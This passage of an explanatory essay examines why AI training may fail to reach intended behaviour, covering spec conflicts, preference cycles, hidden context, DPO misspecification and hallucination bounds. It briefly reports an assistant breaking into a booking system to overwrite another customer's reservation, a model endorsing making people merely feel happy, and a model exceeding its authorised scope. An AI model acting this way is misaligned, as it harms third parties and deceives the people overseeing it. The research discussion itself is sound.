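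Different companies may want different behaviour, so these numbers alone don't show that any one company's intention is contradictory. A more direct test checked five OpenAI models against OpenAI's Model Spec, which Zhang and colleagues describe as the only detailed specification then public. Three judge models (Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) read the specification and assessed each response, which failed if most of them called it non-compliant or ambiguous. All five models failed in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most and 0.7% of those where they disagreed least.

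If five very different responses all fail, the rules may be at fault. For example, some requests carry a risk that the specification doesn't list but could come from a legitimate researcher. According to Zhang and colleagues, refusing such a request breaks the rule to assume the best intentions, while helping breaks the safety rules.

However, five failures don't prove that every possible response would fail. For example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, and the judges flagged the refusals because the specification also requires models to present views from across the spectrum of opinion. Writing the essay may have complied with the specification, in which case the models failed to follow consistent rules. The scenarios are also deliberately difficult, so 9.7% is not an estimate for ordinary conversations.

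The judges' limited agreement is another weak point. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected from chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and a model supplied it. One judge accepted it because it contained no falsehoods, and another rejected it because leaving out established science made it inaccurate. Zhang and colleagues checked such disagreements and attribute most to different readings of the rules rather than oversights. If one judge's objection is enough to fail a response, the 9.7% rises to 49.4%.

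Developers also use AI judges in training, so these disagreements can give a learner conflicting corrections. Suppose a learner predicts whether each response complies, and one of the three judges, picked at random each time, corrects it. On average, two of the judges disagree on 28% of responses, and any verdict on those responses contradicts at least one of the two. The best possible rule from any class therefore conflicts with at least 14% of the corrections.

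### Ranking the rules and revising them

Developers can remove contradictions by giving every rule its own rank and specifying that the higher rule always takes precedence. A model that follows the higher rule then does what the developers intended, even if it breaks a lower one.

The Model Spec has a partial ranking of this kind, the "chain of command". Maginative's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec to Better Balance User Freedom with Safety Guardrails* gives the order as platform rules first, then developers' instructions, then users'. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* adds that benefiting humanity is the company's goal, and that models should follow the chain of command instead of pursuing that goal on their own. OpenAI therefore makes many of the trade-offs when it writes the rules, so the model doesn't have to make them in every conversation.

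This ranking was already in place when Zhang and colleagues published their test. It settles conflicts between a developer and a user, but not conflicts between platform rules, where Zhang and colleagues found frequent tension. It also doesn't settle what a rule means. Worked examples could help clarify that, but *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a long critique of the February 2025 version, criticizes the examples for often describing conveniently easy situations.

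OpenAI also revises the rules. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) attributes some of the February changes to outside feedback, and Naftiko's *OpenAI Model Spec*, a third-party listing, links to a version dated October 27, 2025. The OpenAI Podcast episode *Inside the Model Spec* (2026) covers how the company keeps revising the document in response to feedback, use and new capabilities. The failure rates above therefore apply to particular models and a particular version of the rules. OpenAI could also use the scenarios on which the judges split to identify which rules to clarify next.

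But each revision may change the target, so that an old correction contradicts a new one. Suppose the developer discards outdated corrections and restarts the learner at every revision. If each version of the target is in the class, the Standard Optimal Algorithm makes at most d mistakes per version. With the thresholds, ten revisions would produce eleven versions and allow up to 33 mistakes. The total stays finite as long as the revisions eventually stop.

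### Preferences that form a cycle

No specification covers every judgment about what makes a good response, so developers show people pairs of responses and ask which they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, which scores each response, and then train the language model to produce responses with high scores.

Suppose a user asks how to answer an insulting email, and the possible responses are a firm reply (A), a friendly reply (B) and advice to wait a day (C). People fall into three equal groups.

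| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | A | B | C |
| One third | B | C | A |
| One third | C | A | B |

Majority preferences can form a cycle, called a Condorcet cycle, even when each person's ranking is consistent. If three equal groups rank the options A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No reward model can agree with all three majorities, because it would have to score A above B, B above C and C above A. The groups don't have to be equal. In the same example in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the cycle appears whenever each group makes up less than half of the population.

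Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that if there are no ties, some reward agrees with every majority preference exactly when those preferences contain no cycle. To build such a reward, we start at any response and keep moving to one that a majority prefers. Without a cycle, we never return to an earlier response, so we must reach one that beats all the others. We give it the highest score, then repeat with the remaining responses, giving each winner a lower score than the last.

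RLHF usually requires more, because the difference between two scores is supposed to match the logarithm of the odds that people prefer one response to the other. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) points out that these log-odds must then add up to zero around any loop of comparisons. Suppose 60% of people prefer A to B, 60% prefer B to C and 60% prefer A to C. Scoring A above B above C agrees with every majority. But no set of scores can reproduce all three percentages, because odds of 1.5 to 1 for A over B and for B over C imply odds of 2.25 to 1, or 69%, for A over C.

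How common cycles are depends on how people's rankings vary. When Liu and colleagues drew random proportions for the six possible rankings of three responses, about 6% of the draws produced a cycle. If people rank at random, at least one cycle becomes almost certain as the number of responses grows. With three people ranking at random, any given three responses form a cycle with probability 1/18. If 300 responses are split into 100 separate triples, the chance that none forms a cycle is (17/18)^100, or about 0.3%. Liu and colleagues prove that the chance of avoiding cycles also shrinks exponentially in a model where some responses are moderately more popular than others.

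Real people's rankings aren't random, and cycles should be much rarer where people broadly agree. A cycle among poor responses also may not matter. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats all three. In their random models, though, an overall winner becomes unlikely as the number of responses grows.

In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), where AI judges compared long answers to questions, the rate of three-way cycles was 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a model may produce cycles by switching between several rankings, each of them consistent. One person with several criteria could do the same. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) ranked AI models by measures such as accuracy and running time, treated each ranking as a vote, and found cycles in 51 of the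 57 subject areas tested. However, it tried many combinations of measures and counted a subject area if it found even one cycle.

Some cycles may come from forcing a choice between responses that are about equally good. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) lists near ties among the common sources of inconsistent data, along with questions that have several defensible answers and groups of annotators who disagree. Its developers try to find such data before it dominates training. *Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) let 24 language models answer "equal" or "depends" when comparing values in the abstract, and every model did so at least 48% of the time. A forced choice would have recorded a preference in all those cases.

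A larger class can represent a cycle if the task is only to predict comparisons. *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a model that takes both responses into account and can favour A over B, B over C and C over A. Choosing a response to the email is harder, because whichever one the model gives, two thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative. If developers changed the response whenever most people preferred another, they would keep moving from A to C, then to B and back to A.

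Nash learning from human feedback, which Liu and colleagues compare with RLHF, instead looks for a mix of responses that no alternative beats more than half the time. In the email example, the mix gives each response a third of the time. Against A, it wins two thirds of comparisons when it gives C, wins a third when it gives B, and ties when it gives A, which averages to one half. The same holds against B and C. This is a consistent target, but whichever response the model gives, most people would have preferred a different one.

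### Facts that the text leaves out

People's judgments can also depend on facts that the model never receives. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call these facts "hidden context". They imagine a chatbot that helps high school students apply to college. Low-income students need to know about the Pell Grant, a US aid program, but most of the chatbot's users have high incomes and would rather read about something else. Two students with different incomes may type the same question, so no rule based only on the text can give each of them the better response. Similarly, a researcher and an attacker may send identical requests for dangerous information.

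Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that standard preference training then ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over all the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between random pairs and a reward model that can assign any scores. At the best fit, each response's predicted average win rate equals its actual one, because otherwise changing its score would improve the fit. A response with a higher score always has a higher predicted average, so the scores rank the responses by their actual averages. The proof also includes a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the ranking.

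The Borda winner can differ from the majority's choice. Suppose three people rank A first, B second and C third, while two people rank B first, C second and A third.

| Response | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Training gives B the highest score, although most people prefer A to both alternatives. A would win if C were left out of the comparisons. The three people who like A best could also make it win by pretending to like B least, which would cut B's average to 40%. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that annotators can have this kind of incentive to misreport. In the email example, all three responses average 50%, so training gives them equal scores.

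The Borda count also doesn't measure how much people care. Suppose 80% of the students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of benefit if the chatbot mentions the grant, while the other 20% have low incomes and gain 20. The average benefit of mentioning it is then 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1 = 3.2 units. If the low-income students gained only 0.5, the average would be −0.7. In both cases 80% of the students prefer that the chatbot not mention the grant, so no training method can distinguish the cases from comparisons alone. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove in general that comparisons alone can't always identify the response with the highest average benefit.

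They found a similar problem in real data, where some annotators had judged which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. A reward model trained on both kinds of judgment receives no information about which standard applied to each comparison. They tested such models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful response. A reward model trained only on the helpfulness judgments preferred the harmful response 52.4% of the time. The rate was 3.7% for a model trained only on the harmlessness judgments and 25.1% for one trained on both.

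They propose predicting a range of scores for each response, because a wide range suggests that hidden facts affect people's judgments. In one version, using the low end of the range cut the rate from 25.1% to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%. This makes the system more cautious where judgments conflict, but it still doesn't identify which student is asking.

If the input included each student's income, the two students would be asking different questions, and each question could have a consistent answer. The chatbot could ask about income, or it could briefly mention the grant to both students for anyone who qualifies.

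### When several answers are acceptable

If the developers don't insist on the ideal response for each student, a response that suits both is enough. Most requests have many acceptable responses, and then the target is a set of acceptable responses to each request. For a learner that only has to give one of them, the target is realizable if some hypothesis always gives an acceptable response.

Suppose the target answers 1 only on 3, 4, 5 and 6 of the eight points, but the corrector accepts either answer on 7 and 8. The threshold a = 3 then never errs, even though the target isn't a threshold. As before, halving makes at most three mistakes, provided it eliminates a threshold only when that threshold's answer is unacceptable.

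This can go wrong if the corrector demonstrates only one acceptable answer. If the demonstration at 7 is 0, ordinary Halving eliminates the hypothesis a = 3, although that hypothesis's answer of 1 was also acceptable. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that avoids this problem. Each hypothesis is now a standard for which answers are acceptable. The learner answers, sees one acceptable answer, and never finds out whether its own was acceptable too.

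1. Give every standard a weight of 1.
2. Choose the answer that has the most weight behind it, counting every standard that accepts it.
3. When the demonstration arrives, eliminate the standards that reject it.
4. Double the weight of each standard that accepts the demonstration but rejects the learner's answer, then return to step 2.

The total weight never increases, because step 3 eliminates at least as much weight as step 4 adds. Step 3 eliminates the standards that accept only the learner's answer, and that answer had at least as much support as the demonstration. The true standard accepts every demonstration, and its weight doubles whenever the learner makes a mistake. After M mistakes its weight is 2^M, which can't exceed the number of standards, N. So M ≤ log₂N, or at most 19 mistakes for a million standards.

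The class has to contain the true standard, but it doesn't have to describe how the demonstrator chooses among acceptable answers. Joshi and colleagues argue that this is a weaker assumption than the usual one, which would require modelling how particular students write solutions instead of what makes a solution correct. They also show that training a model to make the demonstrations as likely as possible can fail. Suppose one standard accepts only 0, another accepts both 0 and 1, and the first is true. Every demonstration is 0, which fits both standards, so the trained model may answer 1 on new questions. The weighting algorithm can answer 0, which both standards accept.

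Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, prove that when the true standard is in the class, a learner can avoid mistakes entirely if and only if every question has an answer that all the standards accept. When the true standard may be outside the class, regret can depend heavily on the feedback the learner gets. Their example has one question, three possible answers and three standards, each of which accepts a different pair of answers. They count a standard as wrong whenever its set of acceptable answers differs from the true set. Over T rounds, a learner that sees one acceptable answer per round has a worst-case regret of at least T/9, while one that sees the whole set can keep its regret below 1.6.

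Allowing several answers doesn't always put an end to mistakes. In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies a learner that may give several answers, as long as at least one is correct and the true hypothesis allows all of them. Over T rounds, the best mistake bound is constant, grows like √T, or equals T, depending on the class and ignoring logarithmic factors.

Zhang and colleagues' results look less discouraging if any compliant response will do. At least one of the five OpenAI models gave a response that satisfied most of the judges in 98.9% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 90.3% of the scenarios where the models disagreed most. Satisfying every judge is much harder. In 49.4% of those high-disagreement scenarios, each of the five responses drew an objection from at least one judge. The acceptable responses may also come from different models in different scenarios, whereas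 realizability requires a single model that gives an acceptable response every time.

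## Can the models that training searches represent the intended behaviour, and does training reach it?

Even if the developers' intention is consistent and every request has at least one response they would accept, a trained model could fail to produce the intended behaviour for three reasons. The architecture, the general design of the network, may be unable to compute the behaviour at any size. The architecture may be adequate, but the model may have too few parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. Or some setting of the parameters may produce the behaviour, but training never finds it.

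In the first two cases, the target is outside the class H. In the third, whether it is outside depends on how we define H, though the failures continue under either definition. If H is everything the parameters can express, it contains the target and the failures come from the learner. If H is only what training can produce, the target is outside it.

### Three ways to miss an interval

All three levels appear in a toy network for the eight points, where each unit is one of the nine thresholds. With one unit, the network can't produce the target, which is the interval from 3 to 6. With two units, with thresholds a and b, it can produce every interval by answering 1 when the first unit gives 1 and the second gives 0. Setting a = 3 and b = 7 gives the target. Eight units, in four such pairs, are enough for any rule on the eight points, so the architecture is adequate.

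Suppose training moves one threshold by one step at a time and keeps a change only if it reduces the number of mistakes. If it starts from a = 1 and b = 1, the network always answers 0 and makes four mistakes. Raising a changes nothing, and raising b adds a mistake on input 1, so training stops. If it starts from a = 1 and b = 9, the network always answers 1 and also makes four mistakes. Training then keeps four changes, each of which removes one mistake, and reaches the target.

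In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) divide a trained model's shortfall in a similar way, into three parts. The shortfall is the difference in expected loss between the trained model and the best function of any kind.

- The approximation error is the difference between the best setting of the parameters and the best function.
- The estimation error is the difference between the setting that best fits the finite training data and the best setting.
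- The optimisation error is the difference between the setting that training returns and the one that best fits the data.

Maier and colleagues argue that all three errors are positive in practice, so a trained model almost surely falls short of its objective, however well the developers specified it. The argument needs a small correction, because the optimisation error can be negative when a network that stops training early does better on new inputs than the one that fits the training data best. But a negative optimisation error can't cancel out the approximation error, since no setting does better than the best one in the class.

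But a model can have a positive error in this sense without making any mistakes. Suppose the ideal model gives an acceptable response a probability of 100%, and the trained model gives it 99%, so the trained model has a positive loss. It still answers correctly every time if the system always outputs the most probable response, but it fails once in a hundred uses on average if the system picks responses at random according to their probabilities. Maier and colleagues' argument therefore rules out a perfect score, but leaves open whether the mistakes come to an end.

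### A learner smaller than the world

An older argument that the truth must lie outside a learner's hypothesis class concerns models of the world. To model its world exactly, a learner that is part of that world would need an exact model of itself, and *Embedded Agency* (2019) points out that this self-model would have to be as big as the whole learner.

A learner with n bits of memory has 2^n possible internal states. If the rest of the world contains at least one bit that can vary independently of that memory, the whole world, including the learner, has at least 2^(n+1) possible states. The learner therefore can't have a different internal state for each state of the world. Giving it more memory doesn't help, because the world that contains it grows by the same number of bits.

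*The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) makes the idea precise using worlds like Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells in which a cell's next colour depends only on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Such a grid can carry out any computation, so a finite patch of it can act as a learning agent. The patch's size limits the agent's memory and computing power, and however large the patch is, the surrounding world has more of both.

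Even unlimited computing power doesn't guarantee that the hypothesis class contains the true environment. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every environment whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. AIXI's own behaviour can't be approximated this way, so its class excludes a world that contains a second AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) concludes that theorems that assume the true environment is in the class don't apply in such a world.

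Choosing acceptable behaviour is often much easier than describing the world, because many different states of the world call for the same response. A thermostat keeps a room comfortable without a model of the weather. A learner that only has to say whether a number is at least 6 can forget everything else about it. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) accordingly describes the task of a small agent in a big world as taking in, keeping and discarding the right information.

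Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that an agent that stops learning does worse than it could. But this conclusion depends on the goal they give the agent, called interactivity, which rewards behaviour that becomes more complex while staying predictable from past experience. Most developers don't want that from a tutoring program, where a fixed rule can be good enough if the acceptable responses don't change.

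In the experiments, ordinary deep networks struggled to sustain this kind of learning, while deep linear networks did better as their capacity grew. Linear networks can represent far fewer functions, so the ordinary ones probably struggled because of how they learned rather than what they could represent.

The argument does carry over to behaviour when the acceptable response depends on something the learner can't work out. Suppose two identical copies of a deterministic model receive the same instruction to choose a different door from the other copy. They always choose the same door, so no setting of the parameters succeeds. A request to break strong encryption is another case, since the correct answer exists but no practical model can compute it. If the developers would accept "I don't know", though, the encryption request is easy to answer.

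### Errors that the class forces

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, models from a poor class must generate false statements. The proof compares producing a valid response with judging whether a given response is valid.

In the judging task, half the examples are valid responses from the training distribution p, and half are errors picked uniformly at random from a set E. Any language model can serve as a judge. If q(x) is the probability that the model produces x, it accepts x when q(x) is above 1/|E|. Let A be the set of responses it accepts. Twice its error rate as a judge is then

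p(outside A) + |E ∩ A| / |E|.

The first term counts valid responses that it rejects, and the second counts errors that it accepts. We can now bound q(E), the probability that the model itself produces an error. Each error in A has a probability above 1/|E|, so the errors in A have a total probability of at least |E ∩ A| / |E|. Everything outside A has total probability q(outside A), of which valid responses can account for at most |V|/|E|, where V is the set of valid responses. If δ is the difference between q(A) and p(A), adding the two parts gives

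q(E) ≥ 2 · (error rate as a judge) − |V|/|E| − δ.

The bound still holds if we replace the judge's error rate with the lowest error rate in the class, because no judge built from the class can do better. This lowest rate is the class's agnostic error at judging. A birthday question has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". If the best judge errs 10% of the time and δ is 1%, the model produces false birthdays at least 18% of the time.

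When each prompt has exactly one right answer among C choices and abstaining isn't allowed, Kalai and colleagues prove a simpler bound, 2(1 − 1/C) times the lowest error rate in the class. They illustrate it with trigram models, which predict each word from the two words before it. The prompt "She lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "her mind", and "He lost it and was completely out of" should continue with "his mind". Both prompts end in "out of", so a trigram model treats them identically. If it chooses "her" with probability h, it is wrong with probability 1 − h on the first prompt and h on the second. The average is one half for any h, so more training can't change it.

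A different class removes this error, and also a newer one. In ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 gave the number of Ds in "DEEPSEEK" as two or three. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and counted one. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the task is difficult partly because models process text in chunks of several letters, and that reasoning steps overcome this.

Other false statements come from the data. A network could easily store everyone's birthday, but a birthday that never appears in the training data can't be inferred from the rest of it. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is an estimation error, which a larger hypothesis class would not reduce.

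The bounds don't imply that every language model must make false statements. As Kalai and colleagues point out, a system with a database of answers and a calculator could say "I don't know" to everything else and never be wrong. The general bound allows this because the system's δ is large. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because when δ is large, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the loss. Later training has different aims, so δ need not stay small.

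Abstaining helps only where the developers would accept it. A model that answers every question with "I don't know" makes no false statements, but nobody intends that behaviour. The intended model answers when it can and abstains when it can't, and training may lead away from this behaviour even if the hypothesis class contains it. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed give no credit for abstaining, so a model that guesses scores higher than one that admits uncertainty. They propose telling the model that a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. With t = 0.9 the penalty is nine points, and guessing raises the expected score only if the answer has more than a 90% chance of being right.

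### The case that the target is already inside

The opposing view is that large networks can represent the intended behaviour, and that any remaining difficulty lies in training. Maier and colleagues partly agree, accepting that networks can probably approximate a broad class of functions as closely as we like, but only if the networks can grow without limit.

A model of finite size could in principle represent the intended behaviour. If a model reads at most 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, it has about 10^500 possible inputs, and a table could list an acceptable response to each. No computer could hold that table. Existing networks can memorise random labels, but they are also far smaller than the table. So any argument that a network can represent the intended behaviour has to rely on that behaviour having patterns the network can use.

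*Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment* (Dragan, 2024) gives a reason to think that networks already contain many of these patterns. Dragan used to worry that a robot told to clean a room would knock down a house of cards, because nobody had told it that people value such things. When she described the situation to Google's Gemini model, it answered that the person probably cared about the house of cards. She now thinks that pretrained models contain much information about what people want, and that the hard part is making it the target of training.

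This suggests a way to build the intended behaviour. If a model could reliably judge whether people would approve of an action, a larger system could propose several actions and carry out only one that passed. The judgement would have to be right on every input, and today it isn't. Dragan asked a model whether it should make people merely think they were happy if real improvements were too costly. It answered no when she asked for a yes or no with an explanation, but yes when she asked for only a yes or no.

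She calls asking the model a promising direction that needs more work, and says she doesn't know how much information about human values models contain. Her examples make it likely that training could reach much better behaviour than it does now, but they don't show that any single setting behaves acceptably on every request.

### Three responses and one adjustable number

A small example shows how representation and training can both go wrong at once. It concerns direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains a language model on people's comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO starts from a reference model π₀ and treats the change in a response's probability as a measure of its reward. If the parameters are θ and the trained model gives response y the probability π_θ(y), the implied reward is

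r_θ(y) = β · ln(π_θ(y) / π₀(y)).

The number β controls how far the model moves from the reference. DPO models the probability that people prefer y to z as σ(r_θ(y) − r_θ(z)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)), and picks the θ that makes the recorded comparisons most probable.

DPO's formula comes from ordinary RLHF, which maximises the average reward minus β times a measure of the distance from the reference model π₀. If the model can assign any probabilities to responses, the best ones are proportional to π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β), and solving for r gives DPO's formula plus a constant. So the derivation assumes that the class contains this ideal model. Viano, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information*, explicitly assume this for every reward within fixed limits and call the assumption standard.

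Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show what can happen when the assumption fails. There are three responses, with true rewards of 1 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C. People therefore prefer B to A 73% of the time, A to C 73% of the time, and B to C 88% of the time. The model has one parameter, θ, and its probabilities for A, B and C are proportional to

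(e^θ, e^(−θ), 1).

The reference model has θ = 0 and gives each response probability 1/3. Apart from a constant, the rewards that DPO can imply for A, B and C are (βθ, −βθ, 0). The true order, B, A, C, requires −βθ > βθ > 0. The first inequality requires θ to be negative and the second requires it to be positive, so no θ gives this order.

Which wrong order results depends on how often each pair is compared in the training data. At θ = 0, DPO predicts 50% for every comparison. Each comparison of A with C pushes θ up in proportion to the 23-point gap between 73% and 50%. Each comparison of A with B pushes it down twice as much, because θ moves those two responses in opposite directions. Each comparison of B with C pushes it down in proportion to 38 points. So θ ends up positive exactly when the number of A–C comparisons exceeds twice the number of A–B comparisons plus 1.65 times the number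 of B–C comparisons. The next table assumes that β is 10 and that the recorded preferences match the true percentages.

| A–B comparisons | B–C comparisons | A–C comparisons | βθ | Resulting order | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 0.40 | A, C, B | 0.99 |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | −0.43 | B, C, A | 1.01 |
| 100 | 10 | 10 | −0.49 | B, C, A | 1.02 |

In the first row, training makes the best response the least likely, and the average reward falls below the reference model's 1.00. The changes are small because a β of 10 keeps the model close to the reference. Gopalan and colleagues stress that neither scarce data nor a weak optimiser causes the failure, since the example allows unlimited comparisons and an exact minimum. Ordinary RLHF with an accurate reward model would never lower the average reward.

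Their remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each response's implied reward during training. These additions must not change the model that ordinary RLHF would choose, so in this example A and B must receive the same addition. If A and B each receive 1.5 and C receives 0, the implied rewards become (βθ + 1.5, −βθ + 1.5, 0). Setting βθ to −½ gives (1, 2, 0), the true rewards. Every comparison now fits exactly, so the mix of comparisons no longer matters.

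The model does not use the additions when it responds, though. With βθ at −½, it still ranks B first, C second and A third. AuxDPO finds approximately the setting that RLHF would reach when β is large, but the true order is still outside the class.

Whether this matters depends on what the developers intend. If they want the full order, the target isn't realizable. If they only want B to be the most likely response, any negative θ achieves that, and in the first row DPO misses the target only because of its training data.

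Gopalan and colleagues also tested AuxDPO on real language models. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on general preference data, then tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. It got 25% right before this training, 27% after DPO and 39% after AuxDPO. The improvement fits their explanation, but the extra numbers may also help in other ways, so we can't tell from this test how much of DPO's shortfall came from a missing hypothesis.

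### How wrong can a model of people be?

In the DPO example, people's choices follow the assumed formula exactly. Real people are forgetful, short-sighted and easily fooled, so a learner that infers their preferences from their behaviour relies on a partly false model of people. Researchers disagree about how much damage this does.

*Human irrationality* (2021) simulated people with known biases. When the learner modelled a bias correctly, the bias sometimes hindered it and sometimes helped. Wrongly assuming that people were roughly rational did far more harm than the biases themselves. For example, a short-sighted person may walk to a small nearby reward because they can't see a larger one further away. A learner that assumes they can see both will conclude that the larger reward isn't worth much more to them.

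Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, first show that a nearly correct model of people may not be enough to infer their reward accurately. For continuous actions such as steering angles, and for any set of recorded actions, they construct a hypothetical person whose behaviour is as close as we like to the learner's model but whose true reward is far from what the learner infers. The construction changes the person's probabilities only at the exact actions in the data, and they consider it too contrived to be likely in practice.

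Their second answer is more hopeful. Suppose the logarithm of each action's probability is strongly concave in the reward parameters, meaning that it curves downwards everywhere by at least a fixed amount c. Then the expected squared error in the inferred parameters is at most

(2/c) · D,

where D is the average divergence between the person's real behaviour and the learner's model of it. Halving D halves the bound, so better models of people give a better guarantee. The condition roughly means that an action which loses appeal as a reward parameter rises can't regain it as the parameter rises further. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation problem that breaks the condition, but in their tests with simulated biases and with real people playing a moon-landing game, small modelling errors didn't cause large reward errors.

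Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the assumptions and the error measure used by Hong and colleagues. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward best fits the data, which is usually false. They also measure error as the distance between two lists of reward values, which can mislead. Doubling every reward changes the values but leaves the best behaviour the same. If the rewards are tiny, reversing their signs hardly changes the values, yet the best behaviour becomes the worst. Skalse and Abate instead use a distance from 0 to 1 that is 0 only when two rewards rank all policies in the same order.

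By this measure, tiny modelling errors can be ruinous. An example is an error in the discount rate γ, which determines how much a person values a reward one step later. If each state s has a number Φ(s), we can add k(γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)) to the reward for moving from s to s′ without changing the behaviour of a person with discount rate γ. This holds for any k, because the additions cancel over a whole run except for a constant. A learner that assumes γ = 0.99 therefore can't tell the original reward from the one altered using that rate. If the person's true rate is 0.98, the additions no longer cancel and leave k · 0.01 · Φ(s′) at every step. With k = 1,000 this is 10Φ(s′), which could easily outweigh everything the person cares about.

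Skalse and Abate prove that any error in the discount rate, however small, can leave the inferred reward at a distance of at least 0.5 from the true one, which means that the two are close to unrelated. The same holds for errors about how actions change the world. But an error about how randomly the person acts does no harm in the most common models. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) continues this work by analysing how much misspecification developers would have to remove before they could trust the inferred reward.

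The two sets of results are compatible. Skalse and Abate require a guarantee for every possible reward, including ones with enormous hidden additions, while Hong and colleagues assume these ambiguities away and consider an average over data sets. A learner that favours small, simple rewards might avoid the worst cases. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the rewards could help, provided the true reward stays in the restricted set, which is a realizability condition on rewards.

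For language models, the more pressing danger may be large errors in the learner's model of people. Dragan describes a user who asks an assistant to book a table at a full restaurant. The assistant breaks into the booking system and replaces another customer's name with the user's. The user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs-up. If the learner takes this as approval of everything the assistant did, training leads away from the intended behaviour even if the hypothesis class contains it, and more feedback of the same kind makes the problem worse.

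### Telling a missing hypothesis from an unfinished search

Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (August 2026) report that automated researchers mitigated all ten failures they targeted. This is evidence that developers often stop well short of what training can achieve. But mitigation may only make a failure rarer, and ten successful fixes don't by themselves show that one model can avoid all ten failures and everything else the developers object to.

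A month later, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. A hypothesis class that lacks the intended behaviour would explain this failure, but so would poorly chosen training data or a lack of time.

Developers can test between the two explanations without waiting for more such cases, most simply by training on the old and new corrections together. If a model learns the new corrections but starts failing on the old ones, the latest training may only have overwritten what it learned earlier. If joint training fits both sets, some parameter setting handles all of these corrections, and the conflict came from the order of training. If each set fits alone but no run fits both, a missing hypothesis becomes more likely. In the DPO example, some θ fits the A–B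 comparisons exactly and another fits the A–C comparisons, but no θ fits both.

A failed search is weaker evidence about what a class can represent than a successful one. Trained only from a = 1 and b = 1, the toy network would have looked incapable of learning the interval, but it learned it from a different starting point. A developer should therefore try several starting points, longer training and other optimisers before concluding that the class can't represent the intended behaviour.

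Changing the mix of training data gives another clue about whether the class contains the intended behaviour. If one parameter setting matches the true preference rates for every kind of comparison, it is the best setting for any mix. With plenty of data and a good optimiser, changing the mix then shouldn't change the model's behaviour on those comparisons. If the model keeps getting better at some comparisons and worse at others as the mix changes, as in the DPO table, the class probably contains no setting that fits them all. This test can still work when annotators answer inconsistently, as long as the preference rates for each kind of comparison stay the same.

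A developer can test whether the model is too small by training a series of larger ones on the same corrections and measuring the failures that remain.

| Failures that remain as the model grows | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| They shrink towards zero | The smaller models had too few parameters, or were harder to train |
| They level off, but a new training method removes them | Training was not reaching a setting that the class contained |
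| They level off whatever the training method | The architecture can't compute the target, the input lacks a fact that the answer depends on, or the corrections conflict |

With one unit, the toy network always makes at least two mistakes on the eight points, but with two units it can get all eight right. The trigram model's error rate would level off at one half, no matter how many parameters the model had.

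The developer has to count failures on new requests too, since a large model can memorise a fixed list of corrections. If failures on new requests also keep falling as the model and the data grow, the best model in the class must do at least that well. The tests can therefore put an upper limit on how often it fails, but they can't show that it never does.
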